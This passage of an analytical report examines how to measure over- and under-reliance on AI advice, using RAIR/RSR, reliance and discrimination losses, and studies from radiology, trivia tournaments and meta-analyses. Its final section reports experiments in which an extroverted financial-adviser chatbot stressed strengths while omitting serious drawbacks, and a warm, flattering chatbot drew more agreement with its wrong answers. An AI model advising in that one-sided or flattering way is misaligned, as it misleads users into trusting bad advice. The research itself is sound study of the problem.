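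The eight rows also work best when there are only two possible answers. Suppose the inspector has to choose between "sound", "cracked" and "porous", and the casting is sound. If the inspector first says "cracked" and then adopts the AI's "porous", the inspector has relied on the AI, but the case falls into the first row, along with cases where the inspector and the AI agreed from the start.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

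Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two numbers, one for good advice and one for bad:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would score 1 on each. In the casting example, RAIR is c and RSR is 1 − w.

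| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Reliance level | 62% | 93% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 58% | 94% |
| Accuracy in disagreements | 76% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 80% |

A supplier who reported only RAIR could present the new tone as an improvement. Overall accuracy falls by only four points because it includes 66 castings on which the tone made no difference. Accuracy in disagreements, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses alongside RAIR and RSR, falls by 11 points.

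Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for the pair to beat the AI alone, assuming that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with. The person must rescue more cases by rejecting bad advice than they lose by rejecting good advice:

RSR × cases where only the person is right > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI is right

Before the change, the inspector rescued 0.70 × 12 = 8.4 castings and lost 0.20 × 22 = 4.4. Afterward, the inspector rescued 1.2 and lost 1.1. The condition still holds, but only by 0.1 castings. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" whenever the pair achieves complementary performance, so an inspector who accepts nine in ten of the avoidable errors would still meet their definition.

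RSR can also look good for the wrong reason. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted.

| | Verdict only | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
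| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People mostly kept their own answers whatever the AI said. They adopted 28% of the wrong advice that contradicted a correct answer (an RSR of 72%) and only 30% of the right advice that contradicted a wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people rejected right advice almost as often. A tester can check whether people can tell good advice from bad by subtracting 1 − RSR from RAIR. The result is close to zero if they can't. Here it was about 1 percentage point without the highlighting and 8 with it. For the inspector, it fell from 50 points to 5 when the AI's tone changed.

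The experiment also measured trust, using four questions. People who reported more trust in the AI had higher RAIR and lower RSR (p < 0.01 for both), as the argument about over-trust predicts. The two estimated effects were nearly equal in size, so with an AI that was right half the time, the extra good advice that trusting people accepted would have roughly cancelled out the extra bad advice. The trust questions came at the end, so people's reliance on the AI could also have affected how much they trusted it.

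Explanations can also move RAIR and RSR in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case (99% confidence interval 0.3% to 32.9%), but lowered RSR compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6%). Both intervals range from a trivial effect to a very large one, so the direction of each effect is better established than its size.

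The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why a single score can mislead. Adding written explanations increased how often people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points when they saw one combined verdict and by 3.8 when they saw all three. But the explanations made people follow the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, with no detectable difference between the two increases (p = 0.39). The score rose because the AI was right about three-quarters of the cars. Mishra and colleagues warn against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people spot bad advice.

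### Separating too much reliance from poor judgement

Guo and colleagues argue that counting accepted errors can give the wrong diagnosis. Suppose an inspector who can't tell good advice from bad sides with the AI in 60% of disagreements and scores 76. Accepting every AI answer would score 80, so this inspector relies on the AI too little. But the inspector accepted 15.2 wrong answers and rejected only 8.8 right ones, which the traditional count would treat as too much reliance.

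Their other objection is that the count treats a close call like a blunder. Following an AI that had a 51% chance of being right, when one's own answer had a 49% chance, is sensible even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore judge how often people follow the AI by the results they could have expected, using four scores:

- **Rational baseline:** the better of always following the AI and never following it. For the castings, this is 80.
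- **Rational benchmark:** the best expected score for someone who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's in each case, making perfect use of the available information. If that information always reveals who is right, the benchmark is 58 + 22 + 12 = 92.
- **Mis-reliant benchmark:** the best score such a chooser could get if they had to accept the AI's answer in the same share of disagreements as the real person.
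- **Actual score:** 84.0 before the change of tone and 80.1 after it.

The shortfall from the benchmark then divides into two parts:

Reliance loss = rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark

Discrimination loss = mis-reliant benchmark − actual score

Before the change, the inspector accepted the AI's answer in 21.2 of the 34 disagreements. A perfect chooser who accepted that many would accept only right answers and miss 0.8 of the AI's 22 right answers, for a score of 91.2. After the change, the inspector accepted the AI's answer in 31.7 disagreements. A perfect chooser who had to accept that many would accept all 22 right answers and 9.7 wrong ones, for a score of 82.3.

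| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 91.2 | 82.3 |
| Actual score | 84.0 | 80.1 |
| Reliance loss | 0.8 | 9.7 |
| Discrimination loss | 7.2 | 2.2 |

Before the change, nearly all the shortfall came from misjudging which answers to accept, but afterwards most of it came from accepting too many.

When there are two possible answers and the chooser is perfect, you can calculate both losses from just two counts: the wrong AI answers that the person accepted after being right at first, and the right AI answers they rejected. The reliance loss is the difference between the counts, and the discrimination loss is twice the smaller count. Before the change, the counts were 3.6 and 4.4, so the reliance loss was 0.8 and the discrimination loss was 7.2. After it, the counts were 10.8 and 1.1, so the reliance loss was 9.7 and the discrimination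 loss was 2.2.

The fall in discrimination loss doesn't mean the inspector became a better judge of the AI, because someone who accepts nearly every answer has few choices left to get wrong. Accepting every answer would bring the loss to zero. A fairer test compares the inspector with someone who accepts the same number of answers at random. Random acceptance would have produced a discrimination loss of about 15 castings before the change and 3 after it. The inspector avoided about half of that loss before the change but only a quarter afterwards.

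To compare different tasks, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 12 castings here. The reliance loss after the change is then 9.7/12, or 81% of what good teamwork could have added. This scaling exaggerates losses when there is little to gain. If the benchmark were 81 instead of 92, a loss of five castings would be 500%, so a tester should report the unscaled figures as well.

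The method can also measure losses in money. At the earlier costs of $300 per missed crack and $100 per false alarm, mistakes in disagreements cost $1,520 before the change, including $80 of reliance loss, and $3,350 after it, including $2,910 of reliance loss.

The tester has to calculate each person's losses separately, as Guo and colleagues do, because pooling people's decisions first can hide who relies on the AI too much or too little. Suppose one inspector accepts every answer and another accepts none. Their reliance losses are 12 and 22 castings, an average of 17, and neither has any discrimination loss. If the tester pools their decisions, the total loss is still 17 castings, but 5 are counted as reliance loss and 12 as discrimination loss. The supplier might then train both inspectors to spot the AI's mistakes, when the first needs to trust it less and the second needs to trust it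 more.

### Why a perfect chooser is too strict a standard

A score of 92 is an upper bound. Some cracks leave no visible sign, so no real inspector could know in every disagreement whether the AI was right.

Suppose the casting's surface is the only clue to whether the AI is right. Of the 34 disagreements, 20 concern smooth castings, where the AI is right 18 times, and 14 concern rough ones, where it is right 4 times. The best policy is to follow the AI on smooth castings and ignore it on rough ones, which scores 58 + 18 + 10 = 86. Against that benchmark, the inspector's discrimination loss before the change is 1.5 castings instead of 7.2, and the reliance loss is 0.5. After the change, the discrimination loss is 0.9 and the reliance loss is 5.0. Too much reliance is still the main problem after the change, but the inspector had much less room to improve before it.

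Scoring people against the perfect chooser therefore tends to blame them for missing what nobody could have seen. To address this, Guo and colleagues calculate the benchmark in two ways. The upper estimate assumes the chooser knew the experiment's results in advance. For the lower estimate, they group similar cases, as with the smooth and rough castings, and check that what the chooser learns from some of the data also works on the rest. The diagnosis is more believable if both estimates show the same main source of loss.

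### The experiment by Bansal and colleagues

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the most relevant to over-trust, tested whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either does alone. In earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI would have done even better alone, so Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

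The experiment had 1,626 participants, recruited online, and three tasks. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. The third used questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. In pilot studies, people working without the AI got 85–87% of the reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right.

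Some participants in the main experiment worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence from the start, and most of these also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or a short argument. One version explained only the AI's top answer, and another also explained its second choice. An adaptive version explained the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

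Every version of the human-AI team scored higher than both the AI alone and people alone. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the team's score on any task. On beer reviews, people who also saw an explanation of the AI's preferred answer scored 88%.

The average combined two opposite effects. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had got those reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

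People's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to how much it helped them. On beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it gave adaptive explanations written by an expert, compared with 57% when it gave only its answer and confidence, but the explanations did not improve accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations had encouraged blind trust. They saw participants accept the AI's answers more often, but didn't ask them how much they trusted the AI.

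### What the re-analyses found

Guo and colleagues re-analysed the LSAT results and agreed that participants followed the AI too often, whichever explanation they saw. But this lowered their scores very little, because if they had followed the AI just as often, but on the right questions, they would have scored almost as well as the benchmark. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI. Explanations did not significantly reduce this loss or the loss from following the AI too often. Using the lower estimate of the benchmark led to the same conclusion.

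The method requires each person's own answer, but participants who worked with the AI in this experiment never gave one, so their answers have to be estimated from people who worked alone. Someone who ignored the AI and reached the same answer independently could then be counted as following it. This would overstate how often people deferred to the AI, and might also distort how well they seemed to choose.

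The second experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than people that the benchmark was barely above the score for always following the AI. Participants scored lower than that under every form of assistance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can improve on each other, since people had almost nothing to add. They also found that telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, although the reliance loss was similar. Acceptance rates alone might not have explained why people who were told the accuracy scored better.

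In the third study, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction with the question, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them tell which predictions to rely on.

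### Whether over-trust is the main problem

The LSAT result suggests that people would not do much better with AI if they simply trusted it less. For example, before the change of tone, a general warning that lowered both of the inspector's acceptance rates by 0.1 would have reduced the score from 84 to 83, because most of the extra rejections would have been of good advice. The inspector instead needed a better way to tell which answers to doubt.

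Reliance loss is small when people reject about as many right answers as they accept wrong ones, even if they accept many wrong ones. The inspector accepted 3.6 avoidable errors per batch when the reliance loss was only 0.8. If those errors were missed cracks, the company would still want to prevent them.

A small reliance loss also doesn't rule out over-trust in particular kinds of case. If the clerk with the invoice AI accepted too many of its readings of handwritten invoices and rejected too many of its readings of printed ones, the two mistakes could cancel out in the reliance level and show up only as discrimination loss. A vendor who cites a low reliance loss as proof that users don't over-trust its AI should therefore show the figures for each kind of case.

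The change of tone illustrates the opposite situation, where trust rose across the board and reliance loss became the larger part of the shortfall. Three re-analysed experiments can't establish which situation is more common. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that steps to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. A tester has to calculate both losses for the AI in question.

### Estimates, ranges and free text

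These methods assume that the person ends up with either their own answer or the AI's. Guo and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle in between. Suppose a shopkeeper values a lamp at £40, the AI estimates £80 and the lamp sells for £70. A final estimate of £60 matches neither answer, but reduces the shopkeeper's error from £30 to £10. A tester can instead compare the person's error before and after the advice, separately for cases where the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate and cases where it was further away.

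If the AI gives a range, such as £60 to £90, the tester could adapt RAIR and RSR. RAIR would become the share of cases in which the person moves into the range, counting only cases where their first estimate was outside it and the true price was inside. RSR would become the share in which the person stays outside the range, counting only cases where the range misses the true price and their first estimate was closer to that price than any figure in the range. An AI that always said "£10 to £500" would nearly always be right, but its range would be too wide to help anyone, so the tester should still measure how far the final estimate is from the true price.

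Written answers are harder to score because one paragraph can contain both good and bad advice. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of the appropriateness measures for cases where the AI's answer is right but its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. For a longer document, a tester could treat each factual claim as a separate case and record whether the reader kept the true ones and corrected the false ones. The reader would have to answer questions about those facts before seeing the document, since otherwise the tester couldn't tell whether the AI introduced an error or the reader already believed it.

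## Telling too much trust from too little

A rise in trust can help or harm, so a tester has to compare it with the change in joint performance. Two counts of avoidable mistakes help explain the result: cases where people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and cases where they kept a wrong answer over the AI's right one.

| Trust | Joint performance | What this suggests | What would confirm it |
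|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | People had trusted the AI too little | Rejections of right advice fell by more than acceptances of wrong advice rose |
| Up | Down | People now trust the AI too much | Acceptances of wrong advice rose by more than rejections of right advice fell |
| Down | Up | People had trusted the AI too much | Acceptances of wrong advice fell by more than rejections of right advice rose |
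| Down | Down | People now trust the AI too little | Rejections of right advice rose by more than acceptances of wrong advice fell |

The casting AI's change of tone belongs in the second row. The inspector accepted 7.2 more wrong answers and 3.3 more right ones, and the difference accounts for the whole fall of 3.9 castings. If it hadn't, the supplier would have needed to look for another cause, such as less careful first answers.

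The counts must be numbers of cases, because percentages of different totals can't be set against each other.

The table shows whether a change in trust helped, but not whether trust is now at the right level. Someone whose trust and score both rose may still be rejecting too much good advice.

### Results that mislead

Trust and success can rise together because the AI got better. Suppose the supplier introduces the confident tone together with a more accurate AI. Both the AI and the inspector are now right on 62 castings, only the AI on 25, only the inspector on 8 and neither on 5. With the old tone (c = 0.8, w = 0.3), the inspector would score 87.6 with this AI. With the confident tone (c = 0.95, w = 0.9), the score is 86.6. Trust and the score are both higher than they were with the original AI, so the update looks like a success, but the inspector gets about one more casting in every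 hundred wrong than with the old tone. The supplier can discover this only by testing both tones with the same AI answers.

An average can also hide a gain on some cases and a loss on others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but didn't improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy rose when the AI rated an abnormality as very unlikely and fell when its estimate was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

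A small study can miss a real fall in scores. If inspectors judged 200 castings with each tone, the margin of error on the difference in scores would be about 7.5 points, so a true fall of 3.9 points could easily come out as "no significant difference". To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the supplier would need about 1,500 castings per tone. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 30% to 90%, so measuring that would reveal the problem much sooner. It would take about ten cases per tone in which only the inspector was right, and roughly 80 castings would supply them. Both totals are minimums, because one inspector's decisions aren't independent. Anyone who says that a change did no harm should state the largest fall their study can't rule out.

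In a workplace, the tester may not know the right answers. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged; by the second, they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or stopped questioning them, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't say which. Death rates were roughly the same before and after the AI arrived, but they are a crude measure of diagnostic mistakes. The hospitals could find out more by having specialists re-read a sample of flagged scans without seeing the AI's answer. If radiologists were accepting more false alarms in the second year, learning would not fully explain the drop in rejections.

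### The case for raising trust

Rejecting good advice out of scepticism also does harm, and in some recent studies it did a great deal. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports a test of an AI on X-rays of children who might have intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The AI alone detected 81.7% of the children who had it. Three radiologists detected 49.7% without the AI and 47.6% with it. When they had the AI's help, they must therefore have rejected its correct warning for at least 34 of every 100 sick children.

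The radiologists did use the AI to rule the condition out. The share of healthy children they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 93%, compared with 82% for the AI alone, though much of that gain came from one radiologist. Whether they should have followed the AI more depends on how common the condition is and how serious each kind of mistake is. If one child in ten had it, radiologists who followed the AI every time would find 34 more sick children per thousand examined, but would also raise about 102 more false alarms.

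People can also rely too little on an AI that is already helping them a lot. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. A company that saw such a large gain might not check whether its staff were still ignoring good advice.

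*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who reviewed legal cases with and without an AI. Some assisted reviewers accepted wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right, but more often the AI's advice led to correct answers on points that unassisted reviewers got wrong. Withholding the AI to prevent over-reliance would have made the reviews less accurate.

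The case for trust also gets stronger as AI improves. With the original casting AI, more trust lowered the score only if w rose more than 1.8 times as much as c. With the more accurate AI, w would have to rise more than 3.1 times as much (25/8), because there are fewer cases in which only the inspector is right. If the AI improved until there were no such cases, accepting all its advice could not lower the score.

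But raising trust may not be enough to make people use good advice. In the chest X-ray experiment, only 16% of radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice, yet Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, though both came partly from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and an AI both notice the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the researchers' model, the advice can do harm because radiologists count the same evidence twice, while giving the AI too little weight would only reduce the benefit of its advice.

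Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have also called for separate roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a Radiological Society of North America press release (RSNA, 2025).

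### What the pooled experiments show

The best-known evidence that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone is now partly out of date, because most of it predates generative AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23), where g is a difference in standard deviations.

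Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73% and the team 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

Malone told MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but an inspector with the same judgement can beat one AI and do worse than another. The inspector with c = 0.8 and w = 0.3 beat the original AI by four castings. Suppose a stronger AI were right and the inspector wrong on 30 castings, and the reverse were true on 5. With the same c and w, the inspector would correct 3.5 of the AI's mistakes but reject 6 of its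 right answers, finishing 2.5 castings behind it.

The shortfall appears again in newer experiments, after early signs that it might be disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The interval overlaps the earlier one, so this isn't evidence that the shortfall has grown.

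Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update measured the AI alone, so most research on generative AI can't show whether a person's involvement lowered the score. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

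Reviews of radiology studies also tend to find that AI helps readers, but they don't show that readers improve much on the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies in which clinicians detected 66% of cancers alone and 79% with AI, though the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, readers detected 83% of fractures unaided and 88% with AI, while the AI alone detected 89%. Only three studies tested readers with AI, so the one-point gap is weak evidence that the AI does better alone.

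### Why a team can score below its AI and still accept too many errors

When a team scores below the AI alone, the obvious conclusion is that the person should follow the AI more. This can be true even if most of the team's mistakes are wrong advice that the person accepted. Accepting wrong advice can't put the team behind the AI, because the AI alone would make the same mistakes. The team falls behind only if the person rejects more right answers than they correct wrong ones, which is Schemmer and colleagues' condition in reverse.

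With the more accurate casting AI and the confident tone, the inspector corrects 0.8 of the AI's mistakes and rejects 1.25 of its right answers, so the team gets 0.45 fewer castings right than the AI alone. The inspector also accepts 12.2 of the AI's 13 wrong answers, including 5 that both got wrong. Accepting every answer would gain 0.45 castings, so the inspector is too sceptical to match the AI, but going back to the old tone would gain 1.05, so the inspector is also too trusting to do as well as before.

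Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, found the same pattern in people. Their 58 participants were volunteers from an online game in which players help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood vessels in videos of mouse brains are blocked. Participants judged 40 videos alone, practised on 40 with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time, and then judged 40 more with it. The researchers divided them into three groups by their accuracy without the AI. The last two columns give figures per 100 videos.

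| Unaided skill | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (16 people) | 51% | 67% | 17 of 75 | 16 of 25 |
| Middle (33 people) | 68% | 74% | 17 of 75 | 10 of 25 |
| High (9 people) | 88% | 88% | 7 of 75 | 5 of 25 |

The low-skilled group would have scored 75%, the same as the AI, by accepting all its advice. They scored eight points lower because they corrected 9 of the AI's mistakes but rejected 17 of its right answers. Yet their behavior looks like over-reliance when measured in percentages, since they accepted 64% of the wrong advice and rejected only 23% of the right advice.

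Participants saw the advice from the start, so the AI didn't cause all 16 of the accepted errors. People in this group got about half the videos wrong on their own. If the AI's mistakes were no harder for them than other videos, they would have got about 12 of those 25 wrong without it. On that assumption, its bad advice added about 4 mistakes and its good advice prevented about 20. (Some of the improvement may also be luck, since people who score badly on one set of 40 videos tend to do better on the next.)

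*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* reports a similar difference between experience levels. With AI, senior trainees' accuracy rose from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants' accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.9%, but this gain was not statistically significant.

### Whether people who rate the AI highly gain more

Inkpen and colleagues also asked participants to rate the AI's performance and their own. Among those whose accuracy changed, the ratings went with the results:

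| Rating of the AI | Got better with AI | Got worse with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Above their own | 16 | 1 |
| Equal to their own | 11 | 5 |
| Below their own | 3 | 5 |

This is weaker support for raising trust than it seems, because participants gave the ratings at the end, when the AI might already have helped or failed them. People who are bad at a task also have the most to gain from an AI and the best reason to rate it above themselves. The two groups differed more in their self-ratings (2.87 out of 5 for those who improved, 3.55 for those who got worse) than in their ratings of the AI (3.43 and 3.09), so the people who got worse may have been more overconfident than distrustful. If so, showing them their own mistakes would help them more than praising the AI.

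The kind of mistake the AI made also mattered. Every version was 75% accurate, but one rarely missed a blocked vessel and often raised false alarms, while another did the opposite. Most participants were better at recognising flowing vessels than blocked ones, so they could often see that a false alarm was wrong. They accepted 8 of 25 wrong answers from the false-alarm version and 13 of 25 from the missed-blockage version. In the middle group, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the false-alarm version and from 68% to 72% with the missed-blockage version. Only eight people in that group used the false-alarm version, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. Still, how much a person should defer to an AI can differ between two AIs with the same accuracy.

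### Too much and too little in the same team

A team can trust AI too much and too little in a single afternoon. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, competed alongside 16 AI agents. On bonus questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, and their final answers 81.4%. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have scored 59.2%, and always picking a correct AI answer when there was one would have scored 77.5%.

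These teams achieved complementary performance, but they still failed to adopt a right answer from an AI in 3.7% of the cases where it could have helped them, and were misled into giving up their own right answer in 1.5%. Both rates were much higher in some situations. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to correct themselves 60.7% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a right one more than 10% of the time. Telling teams to trust the AIs more might have helped them when the AIs disagreed, but made them more likely to give up a right answer when both AIs were wrong.

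Gor and colleagues found that teams strong at trivia tended to reject too much of the AI's advice and weak teams tended to accept too much, while teams in the middle came closest to the right balance. The finding is tentative because there were only nine teams, but it suggests that staff at the same company could need opposite guidance about the same AI.

On other questions, an AI could answer without asking its team, unless the team had muted it. One AI interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. The remaining team, a strong one, muted too aggressively. Compared with the best possible timing, 73% of muting decisions came too late, and 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a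 round of 20. Teams therefore left a bad AI on slightly too long more often than they muted a useful one too soon, but muting too soon was the bigger mistake.

### Reaching a verdict

If a change to the AI's manner raised trust, evaluators can compare the avoidable mistakes before and after the change while holding the AI's answers fixed. Trust has risen too far if the extra wrong answers people accept do more harm than the extra right answers do good, even if the team still beats both the person and the AI alone.

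If there is no earlier version to compare, work out what the person would score by always following the AI and by never following it:

- If always following it would score higher than the team does, the person is rejecting too much advice for someone with their ability to judge it.
- If never following it would score higher, the person is accepting too much.
- If the team beats both, compare the two counts of avoidable mistakes. A large gap between them is reliance loss, and the bigger count shows which way the person errs. If they are similar, the shortfall is mainly discrimination loss.

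Evaluators should calculate these figures separately for each important kind of case and weight mistakes by how serious they are. The figures show whether people rely on the AI too much or too little. To tell whether over-trust or under-trust is the cause, evaluators also need to measure how accurate people believe the AI to be.

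## AI behaviour that raises trust without improving results

A developer can make people trust an AI more by changing how it talks, without making its answers any better. The casting AI's confident tone was an invented example, but researchers have run real experiments in which they made chatbots more sociable, warm or agreeable. They then measured what people thought of the chatbots and sometimes how well people did with their help. People often prefer the more pleasant version. Few experiments show that trust rose while results got worse, and the clearest fall in performance came from a chatbot that people rated no more reliable than the alternative.

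### A sociable manner

People may take friendliness as a sign that an adviser is on their side. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of an AI financial adviser, both using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The extroverted version was told to be outgoing, agreeable and open, with little conscientiousness or anxiety. The conscientious version was told to be the opposite.

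Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. The adviser asked questions to work out the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four stocks with the adviser and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. The researchers compared the participant's ranking with the ranking from the expert's scores, using a correlation that is 1 if the two match exactly and averages 0 if the participant ranks the stocks at random. Participants then repeated the task with the other adviser.

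| | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the expert, everyone | 0.12 | 0.26 | Not reported |
| Correlation with the expert, preferences captured | 0.24 | 0.37 | Not reported |
| Willingness to use the adviser (out of 7), everyone | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |
| Emotional trust (out of 7), everyone | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.60 |
| Emotional trust (out of 7), preferences captured | 5.24 | 4.71 | 0.034 |
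| Trust in competence (out of 7), everyone | 6.08 | 5.96 | 0.54 |

("Preferences captured" means that the adviser had correctly identified at least about half of the investor's preferences. For the trust ratings, both advisers had to have done so.)

Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, even though their rankings were closer to chance after talking to it. Emotional trust, measured by agreement with "I feel content about relying on this advisor for my decisions", was significantly higher for the extroverted adviser only in the subset where both advisers had captured the investor's preferences. Participants thought the two advisers were about equally competent.

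The evidence that people preferred the extroverted adviser is much stronger than the evidence that it made their rankings worse. Only 31 people remained after exclusions, and the researchers reported no significance test for the gap in rankings. A correlation based on four stocks is also very noisy. If people ranked the stocks at random, their correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. If the real correlations varied that much, the gap of 0.14 would be about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. After a strict correction for having asked seven questions, the result for willingness to use the adviser would remain significant (0.005 × 7 = 0.035), but the result for emotional trust would not. The reported averages also imply that the emotional trust result came from only 17 people.

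The two advisers also differed in what they told people. The extroverted one used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. The researchers read the conversations and found that it emphasized an investment's strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser was more balanced. If people did choose worse stocks with the extroverted adviser, these omissions could explain it even if trust had not increased.

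A companion study with 29 people showed that advice can improve without people noticing. Participants' rankings correlated at 0.48 with the expert's when the adviser had correct information about the investor's preferences, and at 0.11 when it had no information about the investor, a statistically significant difference. But ratings of emotional trust (5.33 and 5.14) and competence (5.86 and 5.81) hardly differed.

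### Warmth

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) varied only a chatbot's warmth and kept its answers the same, whereas the financial experiment changed the adviser's manner and advice together. In the 2026 study, 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions, each with four possible answers. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically and was right for three questions and wrong for three. The warm version reworded the neutral one to begin with "Amazing question!", include emojis and end with a friendly offer to discuss the topic further. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

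People agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). Warmth increased the odds of agreeing by an estimated factor of about two (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9). It did not significantly change accuracy, either on those questions or overall. One reason may be that people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose a wrong one from the three remaining options.

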